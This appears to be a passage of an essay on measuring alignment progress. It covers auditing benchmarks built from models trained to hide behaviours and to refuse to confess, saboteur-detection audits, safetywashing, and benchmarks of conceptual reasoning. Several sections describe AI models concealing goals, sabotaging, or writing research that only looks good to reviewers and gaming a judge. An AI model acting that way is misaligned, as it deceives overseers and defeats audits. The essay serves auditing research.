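Fabien Roger, a colleague of Marks's, thought the test models were both the hardest part of the proposal and the most valuable. He expected a tool to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never, so he cared little whether it raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. The same 10-point rise in average success across ten models could come from a tool that helps a little with every model or from one that makes a previously invisible flaw obvious in a single model. Roger would much prefer the second tool.

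Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, liked the proposal but worried that the test models would differ too much from the cases that most concern him. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so testing them in many situations often reveals those aims. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems he fears. He also pointed out that a tool might help an AI auditor only because it makes up for a weakness that human auditors don't have.

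Marks agreed that good test models were painful to build. He estimated that the existing one had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work and that he could now make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

### AuditBench

In February 2026 Marks and his collaborators published a much larger set, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), which contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

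An AI auditor questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any of them is right. With each tool, the auditor examined every model 16 times:

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
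| Chat, plus reports from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a version of the model pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool was worth 22.5 points by Marks's measure. The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the auditor then investigated.

The tools have a serious weakness that the averages don't show. On the 14 models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, nine of the twelve tools lowered the success rate. None raised it by more than 2.1 points, which could easily be chance with 224 audits per tool. These models confess least, so they are probably the closest of the four groups to the case that worries Greenblatt.

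Roger's expectation about individual flaws was partly right. In one document-trained model, the auditor noticed a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the text fragments. Other behaviours fell in between. With chat alone, the auditor caught excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 audits.

Other groups soon started to use the benchmark. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a way to expose hidden preferences and scores it with AuditBench's auditor, which gets no credit for a vague conclusion such as "the model seems biased". In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrained a small part of each model on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to learn it faster. This worked on the seven AuditBench models they tried. But they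 measured how fast the models learned instead of using Marks's metric, and acknowledged that they had not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Measuring temperature without a thermometer

AuditBench scores auditing tools, but nobody has a complete list of the hidden flaws in a real model to check those scores against. The makers of the first thermometers had much the same problem. They could not compare a thermometer with the true temperature because they needed a thermometer to know it. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

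Early thermometer makers first needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included the hottest water a hand could bear and the cellars of the Paris Observatory, according to NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*. To test a candidate, they could check whether the liquid in a sealed tube with no numbers on it always stopped at the same height. They trusted the tube at first because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Later they trusted it over their senses, since the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. The boiling point of water varies with air pressure, so a Royal Society committee set up in 1776 recommended a standard pressure.

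The next problem was what to do between the fixed points. If liquid stands at height $h_0$ in freezing water and $h_{100}$ in boiling water, the obvious scale is

$$T = 100 \times \frac{h - h_0}{h_{100} - h_0}$$

This assumes that the liquid expands evenly, and one can't check that assumption without already knowing $T$. Different liquids give different answers, as these figures from the NYU notes show:

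| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three agree at 0 and 100 only because people marked them that way.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he changed details that should make no difference. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. If an object has only one temperature, a type of thermometer that gives it several can't be right. Air thermometers passed the test, but this did not prove that air expands evenly. They could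 all have shared the same error, and Regnault had compared them only up to about 340°C, as the NYU notes point out.

Theory later supplied a better definition. William Thomson, who became Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through Carnot's perfect engine, so that the heat it gives out and the heat it takes in stand in the ratio

$$\frac{Q_{\text{cold}}}{Q_{\text{hot}}} = \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

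Nobody can build such an engine. Thomson and James Joule instead used ordinary thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from ideal ones, then used the results to correct gas thermometers. This method is circular, but that does little harm when the corrections are small. If a thermometer is off by 1% and someone uses it to measure a correction of half a degree, the correction is off by only 0.005 degrees. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect measure that they cannot check to build a better one.

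### Which steps can alignment copy?

The easiest part of a metric to establish is its fixed points, and for auditors these are models that everyone agrees are flawed and models that everyone agrees are fine. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried Anthropic's own auditing methods on five models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, however, so they provide a fixed point only at the easy end of the scale.

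Auditing scores have so far done badly on a test very like Regnault's, because they depend on how the audited model was trained, much as the readings of mercury thermometers depended on the glass. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in models, including a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still did far better on some of these models than on others. Activation oracles, which are AI models that answer questions about another model's internals, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Shuffling the order of the training data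 made little difference, so most of the variation was not random.

An inconsistent score can still be useful if it ranks things correctly. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, writes that a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass", as ImageNet was when models scored lower on new images but kept their order. Researchers who want to improve a method need only the ranking, while a regulator who must decide whether a system is safe needs the score itself to be meaningful. Auditing scores are not yet dependable even for ranking. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that use a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger training.

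Some researchers have begun to look for the causes, which is how iteration would start. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw often damages a model in other ways. One published set of test models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and a model from it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Such damage makes an audit harder for reasons unrelated to concealment. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by another method and restored much of the lost ability. One auditing tool improved most on the models that had recovered most. Reporting such damage alongside each score would be a bit like the Royal Society's committee specifying the air pressure.

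Marks also supervised a test on behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary use of AI models and edited the prompts to find its causes. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI predictor which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that had helped auditors find planted flaws did not improve its predictions. The tools may still be useful in audits, since finding a hidden flaw is a different task. But Marks had worried about this kind of failure, and his own group found it within about a year.

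Regnault could assume that a body has one temperature at a time, but alignment as a whole may not be a single quantity. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that one has to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. A narrower question, such as whether an auditor found a particular hidden goal, avoids most of this difficulty.

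The auditing score can't measure conceptual research directly, because an auditor can't use a definition of "agent" as a tool. But someone has to work out what a dangerous model would hide and how training might produce it, or the test models won't resemble anything auditors need to find. Marks asked for people with detailed ideas about these questions. Conceptual researchers could therefore improve the metric even if their own work never scores well on it.

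### Safety scores that track capability

A score can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is in general. They combined many ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, and then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed it. A simple way to compare two rankings of $n$ models is

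$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models have the same order on safety as on capability, except that the top two swap places, $\rho$ is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Someone who already knew the capability ranking would learn very little from the safety scores.

Scores on many safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, turned out to correlate highly with general capability, though others, such as some tests of social bias, did not. A developer could therefore raise several "safety" scores just by training a larger model and present this as safety progress, which is what the paper's title refers to. A high correlation makes a score poor evidence for any particular piece of safety research, but the improvement may still be real, because more capable models may well make fewer false statements.

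Marks's measure partly avoids this problem. A more capable auditor will probably find more flaws, but $U$ compares the same auditor with and without a tool. The problem returns when the auditor changes, because a better auditor may not need the tool, as Greenblatt suspected of human auditors.

Safety benchmarks can also differ in what they measure. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of them, lists some refusal scores that reward refusing harmful requests and others that penalise refusing harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first kind and terribly on the second.

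One defence is to keep a second test in reserve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems try to raise scores on alignment benchmarks, and the researchers check each improvement on a held-out benchmark for the same underlying problem. They treat lying under pressure and lying because a user told the model to as separate problems that need different tests. The hackathon organisers proposed a more aggressive defence, asking red teams to build models that score well on a safety benchmark but plainly lack the values it was meant to measure. This applies the builder-breaker method to a metric, and it seems a low-effort way to find out whether the metric is one of the bad ones that Marks and Ngo both fear.

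### Which research gets done

Even an accurate benchmark affects what people choose to study. *Position* gives several examples from machine learning. Around 2000, support vector machines did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers switched to them. This was reasonable on the evidence, but neural networks overtook them once people had more data and faster chips. Neural approaches to translation existed in the 1990s, but older statistical methods had been tuned for years, and a new method needed as much tuning to get respectable scores.

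These examples support Ngo's claim that numbers can steer a field away from its best ideas for years. But the ideas in them all eventually succeeded, so the examples can't show how often benchmarks hold back good ideas or how many bad ones they filter out. Benchmarks also helped to vindicate neural networks in the end. For alignment specifically, *Position* also argues that people have to deliberate to work out what counts as aligned or safe, whereas whether a program recognises a cat doesn't depend on who is asking. Nobody has yet established that benchmark scores track real progress in safety as well as they did in capability.

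The paper recommends keeping benchmarks but protecting some funding and places to publish for work that can't be compared on them. This would answer part of Ngo's worry about newcomers, if a career in the protected work is a realistic option.

### Solved problems and understanding

Mathematicians have recently had a similar dispute over a measure that is about as objective as any could be. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

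For a long time, solving famous problems was a very good proxy for progress in mathematics. A mathematician who settled one usually needed a new idea, which others could learn and use elsewhere. An AI system can weaken this connection by producing a correct proof from which people learn little. Mathematicians can then disagree about how much progress they have made, even if they agree on which problems have been solved.

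This also complicates Marks's reply to Ngo. The physicists of 1945 showed that their insight was real by solving a problem that nobody else could, but when an AI system solves a problem, it is less certain that any person has gained the insight. This may not matter much in auditing, because a developer who learns of a hidden flaw can hold back the model without knowing how the auditor found it. It matters more for questions like what makes something an agent, which people want answered mainly to help them think more clearly about other things.

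## Can AI systems judge conceptual research?

Conceptual alignment research has few qualified reviewers, and an AI system can read a paper in seconds. If AI systems could review papers well, funders and editors could have as many reviews as they wanted. Developers who hope AI systems will do the research need good automatic reviews even more, because those systems could write far more than people could read.

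### Checkable work first

Carlsmith expects AI systems to do a growing share of the work of making AI more capable. If alignment research still depends on people, it will probably fall behind, because human researchers are slow and scarce. He therefore wants developers to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. These systems would not have to be superintelligent, and people could keep supervising them.

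People usually evaluate research both by reading it and by considering who produced it and how. They can assume that a colleague was mostly trying to get the right answer. An AI system may have learned to write whatever its reviewers approve of, so reviewers have to rely more on the text. Carlsmith thinks this is manageable where experiments or proofs can expose mistakes, because people have a good record of evaluating such work and companies that want AI systems to cure diseases will also pay to solve the problem. He is more worried about conceptual research, where reviewers can only think and argue.

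He proposes automating the checkable research first, then using a great deal of it to find out when AI systems can be trusted with the rest. For example, researchers could train a model on physics problems of difficulty level 1 and see how well it does at level 2. The result would be some evidence about level 3, where nobody can check the answers. Automated researchers could also look inside a model for signs of dishonesty, or test whether people judge better after hearing two AI systems debate.

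A commenter on the essay saw a problem with the step from level 2 to level 3. A model might learn to produce alignment research that only looks good to people. It would pass at the first two levels, where people can tell the difference, and fail at the third. This is the same problem as the human simulator in ARC's diamond vault example. Looking inside the model might reveal whether it had learned to do good research, but researchers can't yet do this reliably. Carlsmith's order still seems right, because checkable research is also the most likely way to improve methods for looking inside models, though they may not be ready in time.

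Another commenter argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate, because developers can eventually check it against something objective, such as revenue. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible, which is one of his reasons for also wanting developers to slow down.

### One millisecond or ten

Carlsmith's plan assumes that experiments can check automated research. One commenter thought he had underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb small neurotransmitters after releasing them, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. A researcher who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and might then conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method.

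The commenter's explanation was that one of the experiments had measured something else. A neurotransmitter can leave the gap between two cells well before a cell reabsorbs it, so the time it takes to clear the gap is not the reabsorption time. Somebody has to think of this possibility before anyone can test it. The commenter concluded that training on experimental results alone won't produce a good AI scientist, except by luck.

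Carlsmith replied that this didn't make it conceptual research in his sense. If an AI system suggested that the two experiments had measured different things, biologists could probably check. He agreed that science needs conceptual thinking and found this somewhat reassuring, because companies that want AI scientists will have to make them good at it.

Both had a point. Wang and colleagues could confirm by experiment that training had damaged some of the models used for auditing tests, but the scores that earlier users had seen showed no sign of the problem.

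The commenter's stronger objection was that people can't check an AI system's answer when it says a paper isn't missing anything important. If it points to a gap, they can usually check whether the gap is real. The commenter had already seen models approve of an idea without mentioning that it rested on a confusion.

Carlsmith answered that, as long as the system isn't deliberately holding back, this resembles the problem of getting good suggestions from AI in any field. A company that asks for a better neural network design can't be sure it got the best one either. But the company can measure whether the new design beats the old one, which is enough for many purposes. By contrast, a review that reports no flaws is useful only if the reviewer would probably have reported one that existed.

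Researchers could estimate how often it would by planting flaws in sound papers, much as Marks and his collaborators planted them in models. Suppose half of all papers have a serious flaw, and that an AI reviewer catches 80% of these and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing wrong with a paper, the chance that the paper is flawed is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

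That would be a useful review, but the 80% would come from flaws that somebody already knew how to plant. The flaws that matter most in conceptual work may be ones nobody has thought of.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 a group at Redwood Research, working with Anthropic, published a measure of how well models handle such questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests:

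| Test | What the model does | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates critiques of a position | 1,461 critiques | 60% | about 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities or preferences that should fit together | 567 checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | about 100 |

LMCA avoids the question of which conclusions are true. People may never agree whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but they can often agree that an objection doesn't address the claim it is meant to refute. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an argument that seems to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

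One critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because that premise only reports what someone believes. Another critique is that the second premise introduces the "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 and called it excellent.

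Raters also score each critique on six narrower points, such as how central its target is to the position and how much damage it does, but only the overall rating counts toward the index. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. A model can therefore score 100 without matching the experts' numbers. For example, if the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.5 and 1 and the model rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation is perfect and the model scores 100.

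DTBench covers situations where someone can predict a person's choice or where a person deals with a copy of themselves. The best known is Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize alone. Decision theorists disagree about what the player should do, so the index leaves out 130 questions about such views. The scored questions have answers that experts can work out. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes one from a similar set, which asks whether a woman about to play the game with transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask. She should wear one if she would take both prizes when she could see them but only the large one when she couldn't. Random guessing gets 40% of the DTBench questions right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so the test can show almost no further improvement.

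### Consistent and wrong

ACCoRD needs no expert opinion about the answers. It checks whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together. Suppose A is "insects are conscious" and B is "crabs are conscious". In one conversation a model gives A a probability of 30%. In another, a fresh copy of the same model gives "A and B" a probability of 40%. Whenever both statements are true, A is true, so

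$$P(A) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ and not } B)$$

and the model's answers imply that the last term is $0.30 - 0.40 = -0.10$, which is impossible. A trader like those in *Logical Induction* could exploit this by buying a \$1 bet on A for 30 cents and selling one on "A and B" for 40. The trader keeps the 10 cents whatever insects and crabs turn out to be like, because the first bet pays out whenever the second does.

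A model that fails this check has made at least one mistake, and people can tell this without knowing anything about insects. Passing is much weaker evidence that its answers are right. Answers of 90% and 85% pass, and so do answers of 5% and 4%, though both pairs can't be about right. A model that answered every question from one mistaken theory of consciousness could get a perfect score. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat inconsistency as a reason to distrust a model. It would be risky to trust a model because it is consistent, particularly if developers began to train models on checks like these.

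### Seventeen points below the ceiling

The index is a weighted average in which 0 means random guessing:

$$\text{CRI} = 0.6\,\text{LMCA} + 0.2\,\text{ACCoRD} + 0.2\,\text{DTBench}$$

With the estimated ceilings from the table, the highest realistic score is $0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6, give or take 2.1. Companies have released stronger models since, so this record is probably out of date. The best scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling about a year later.

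Much of this rise may reflect general improvement in models, a problem that Ren and colleagues found with many safety benchmarks. When Cooper and colleagues first ranked models on their critiques, newer and larger ones usually did better, as they do on other benchmarks. The match isn't perfect, since Claude Fable 5 was ahead of Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks but behind Opus 5 on this index. Whether the skill came from general progress doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good reviewer, but it does matter to anyone who claims to have improved conceptual reasoning in particular.

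### Whose judgement?

Emery Cooper, a conceptual researcher at Redwood, rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, rated those 16. The dataset has 2,140 ratings, so only 679 are second or further ratings of a critique. At least 782 critiques, more than half, therefore have a single rater, nearly always Cooper.

Cooper's colleagues agree with her fairly well. In the first version of the dataset, they measured disagreement by a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings:

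$$L = 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the size of a difference, "dead weight" is material that does nothing to criticise the position, and "single issue" is how far the critique keeps to one point. (If Cooper found a critique very unclear, only the overall and clarity ratings counted.) On the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Claude Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on centrality times strength and 1 on correctness, for a loss of $0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73$. Average losses against Cooper's first ratings were much smaller:

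| Rater | Critiques in common with Cooper | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 was the best model at the time, and it was already closer to the human raters than one might expect on such subjects.

Four to six people also independently rated 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters who took opposite views of a critique's conclusion still largely agreed about how strong the critique was, which slightly supports the idea behind the dataset. The hardest disputes tended to be about what a text meant. The raters even debated what the main conclusion of one of Oesterheld's own blog posts was.

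The raters agreed more than many grant reviewers do, but they are one small group of people who work together and share a rubric. NIH reviewers also came to agree after discussion within a panel, while separate panels still disagreed. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. A second panel, perhaps of academic philosophers or of alignment researchers with a very different outlook, could rate a few hundred of the critiques without seeing the first ratings. If the two panels agreed, the index would be much more convincing.

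For now, a high score shows that a model can predict the judgement of Cooper and her close colleagues. This is useful because Cooper is a careful reader who rechecked many of her ratings. But the score can't distinguish a model that understands an argument from one that has learned what Cooper would say about it. A model would also lose points for noticing a flaw that the raters had missed. This becomes more likely as models improve, so the test may stop being informative at the ceiling of 85 even if models keep getting better. Other researchers have begun to build on the same ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) measures how a new training method affects models' conceptual judgement by comparing them with one "reference" rater on 747 of the critiques.

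LMCA also covers only part of a reviewer's job. Its raters judge whether a critique damages a position, and a critique can do that even when nobody has reason to care about the position. The index doesn't test whether a model can tell which questions deserve more work.

### Weak critiques in fluent prose

A model might also get a decent score on LMCA by recognising who wrote each critique rather than assessing its quality. Critiques by AI models are disproportionately weak, and the team's long critiques are almost always strong.

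*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from August 2026, tested this while training a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the human ratings. Among critiques the expert had rated at 0.1 or below, the model initially gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Training closed about half the gap between the model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

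The improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model had not just memorised phrases. It could still have learned cues that rewording doesn't remove, such as the kinds of mistake AI models tend to make. The comparison between 29% and 10% is a little unfair to the model-written critiques, because the researchers had chosen some of them for being hard to judge.

Most of the gain came from spotting bad critiques, which is also what the NeurIPS reviewers did best. A cheap AI judge that reliably rejects fluent nonsense would save reviewers a lot of time. Using it to train other models is riskier, because those models would learn to write whatever it scores highly. The researchers expect models to find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

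### When proofs become cheap

Formal questions don't have this problem, because a computer can check a proof without any expert ratings. Even the Fields medallists who criticised AI companies in September 2026 accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. But a statement has to be made exact before anyone can prove it, and few questions about agents have been. Suppose a theorist spends 40 days choosing the question and the definitions, then 60 days on the proof. If AI makes the proof 20 times faster, the project takes 43 days, and the share of time spent on the question and definitions rises from 40% to 93%.

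Carlsmith notes that formal alignment research often contributes mainly the formalisation itself, which no proof can check. Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators had a correct proof but a misleading title. AI systems could now produce hundreds of such theorems, and somebody would have to decide which of their definitions of "model" were worth having. Faster proofs should help with that choice, because theorists can see sooner what follows from a bad definition and drop it. With today's AI systems, Garrabrant and colleagues could probably have tested many more candidate definitions against their list of 17 properties.

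## How can one choose among conceptual alignment agendas?

Even with faster proofs and automatic reviews, people would still have to decide which questions deserve years of work. This is a judgement of pursuit-worthiness, and past progress is only partial evidence for it. Philosophers who study pursuit-worthiness often start from the work of Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who also worked for decades as a scientist for the US Coast Survey.

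### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce considered hypotheses partly in terms of the resources needed to test them. In a 1901 passage, republished online in 2013 as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, he observed that disproving one hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, while the number of untested ones may be infinite. The resources he counted were "money, time, energy, thought", according to *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research*.

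It sometimes makes sense to test an unlikely hypothesis first, if it is much quicker to test. Suppose a researcher has two rival explanations, at most one of which is right. The first has a 5% chance of being right and takes a day to test, and the second has a 60% chance and takes 40 days. Starting with the unlikely one takes $1 + 0.95 \times 40 = 39$ days on average, and starting with the likely one takes $40 + 0.4 \times 1 = 40.4$ days.

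Peirce also valued hypotheses that are informative even when they fail, and compared them to good moves in the game of twenty questions. A player who asks "Is it alive?" learns about as much from a no as from a yes, and twenty questions that each halve the possibilities can pick out one object from about a million. A player who asks "Is it Napoleon's hat?" wins at once if the answer is yes, but learns almost nothing from a no.

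In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished between scientists choosing which theory to treat as if it were true, which he called the context of acceptance, and choosing which theory to work on, which he called the context of pursuit. Fischer explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that Laudan needed the second context because a new theory has little support when hardly anyone has worked on it. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, a new one would never get the chance to catch up.

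Laudan's rule was to pursue whichever approach has recently been solving problems fastest, even if it has solved few so far. This rule is hard to apply to a young conceptual agenda, which may have solved only two problems in five years, the second of which is still disputed.

More recent work returns to Peirce's comparison of costs and gains. *Rationally warranted promise* builds it around the virtues of theories, an idea it takes partly from Kuhn, and Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, develops it into a family of decision models. In a very simple model of this kind, the value of pursuing an idea is

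$$W = pG + (1-p)L - C$$

where $p$ is the chance that it works, $G$ is the gain if it does, $L$ is the value of learning that it doesn't, and $C$ is the cost. A long shot with $p = 0.05$, $G = 100$, $L = 5$ and $C = 2$ is worth 7.75. A safer project with $p = 0.6$, $G = 10$, $L = 1$ and $C = 5$ is worth only 1.4. But if success at the long shot would bring a gain of just 20 and its failure would teach nothing, it is worth −1.

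Nobody can measure these quantities for an alignment agenda, but the formula helps identify what people disagree about. Lichtenstein, in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues from cases in astronomy, geology and biology that scientists who choose different research programmes often disagree less about which has succeeded so far than about which will turn out best or which questions matter most. The same seems true of alignment. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists research that people can do today, intended to be useful to AI developers for the safety of future systems, and almost all of it is experimental. Someone could accept every result of this research and still prefer a theoretical agenda because they expect experimental methods to fail on much more capable systems.

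### Should everyone back the favourite?

Even if researchers agreed on which agenda was best, they shouldn't all join it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point with a simple model in 1990. Suppose that ten researchers can divide themselves between two approaches to one problem, and that at most one approach can work. With $n$ people on each, let the chances of success be

$$P_A(n) = 0.6\,\frac{n}{n+2}, \qquad P_B(n) = 0.3\,\frac{n}{n+2}$$

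Approach A is twice as promising as B for any given number of people, but each extra person adds less than the one before:

| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 48% | 15% | 63% |
| 6 | 4 | 45% | 20% | 65% |
| 4 | 6 | 40% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The best division is six people on A and four on B. Moving two people from a crowded A to an empty B lowers A's chance of success by two percentage points and raises B's by fifteen. But if each researcher considers only which approach is more likely to succeed, they will all choose A, and the community's chance of success will fall to 50%.

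Kitcher argued that a less noble motive, wanting to win a prize, can help. If the winning group splits the prize equally, each of the $n$ people working on A can expect $P_A(n)/n$ of it. With six people on A and four on B, that is 7.5% for each member of A and 5% for each member of B, so someone on B switches to A. With seven on A and three on B, nobody gains by switching, and the community's chance of success is 64.7%, almost the best possible.

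The argument needs a prize that people can award, but in conceptual research people seldom all agree that someone has won. It also assumes that the researchers know both formulas. A funder choosing among alignment agendas can still ask how much one more person would add to each. That person may add more to a neglected second choice than to a crowded favourite.

Communities can also abandon an approach too early. Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, simulated researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better and learns from their own results and those of the people they hear from. If everyone hears about an unlucky early run of results, they may all drop the better treatment for good, because a treatment nobody uses produces no more data. In papers from 2007 and 2010, Zollman found that communities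 with fewer connections took longer to settle on a treatment but chose the better one more often, because some members had not heard about the bad results and kept using it.

If the first results on a good idea are misleading 20% of the time, a community that shares everything loses the idea 20% of the time. Three groups working separately will all be misled only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the time, and a group that stays with the idea may later convince the others. Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach tissue, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

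In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran Zollman's model over a wider range of conditions. They found that less communication helps only when learning is hard, because the researchers are few, their experiments are small, or the two options are nearly equal. Otherwise, well-connected communities are just as accurate and reach their conclusions sooner. Conceptual alignment research has few people and weak evidence. But the researchers in the model can always run another trial, which conceptual researchers often can't, so it would be rash to restrict communication because of this result. It seems safer to fund a few groups that make up their own minds and publish what they find.

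### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth leads work on natural abstractions. He suspects that the structure of the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so that very different minds will arrive at the same ones. His standard example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time even a superintelligence can use almost nothing about the gas's past except its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. If AI systems use the same summaries that people do, people have a better chance of finding familiar concepts inside those systems.

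Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of this precise. A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain what they observe, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose a bag holds one coin that lands heads 40% of the time and another that does so 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 2,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first thousand results, $X_2$ the second thousand, and $\Lambda$ which coin it was. Then $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

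- Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- $\Lambda$ can be read off from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The coin meets the first condition exactly and the second almost exactly. With only ten flips in each half, it would fail the second, because each half would favour the wrong coin about 17% of the time and be tied another 20%.

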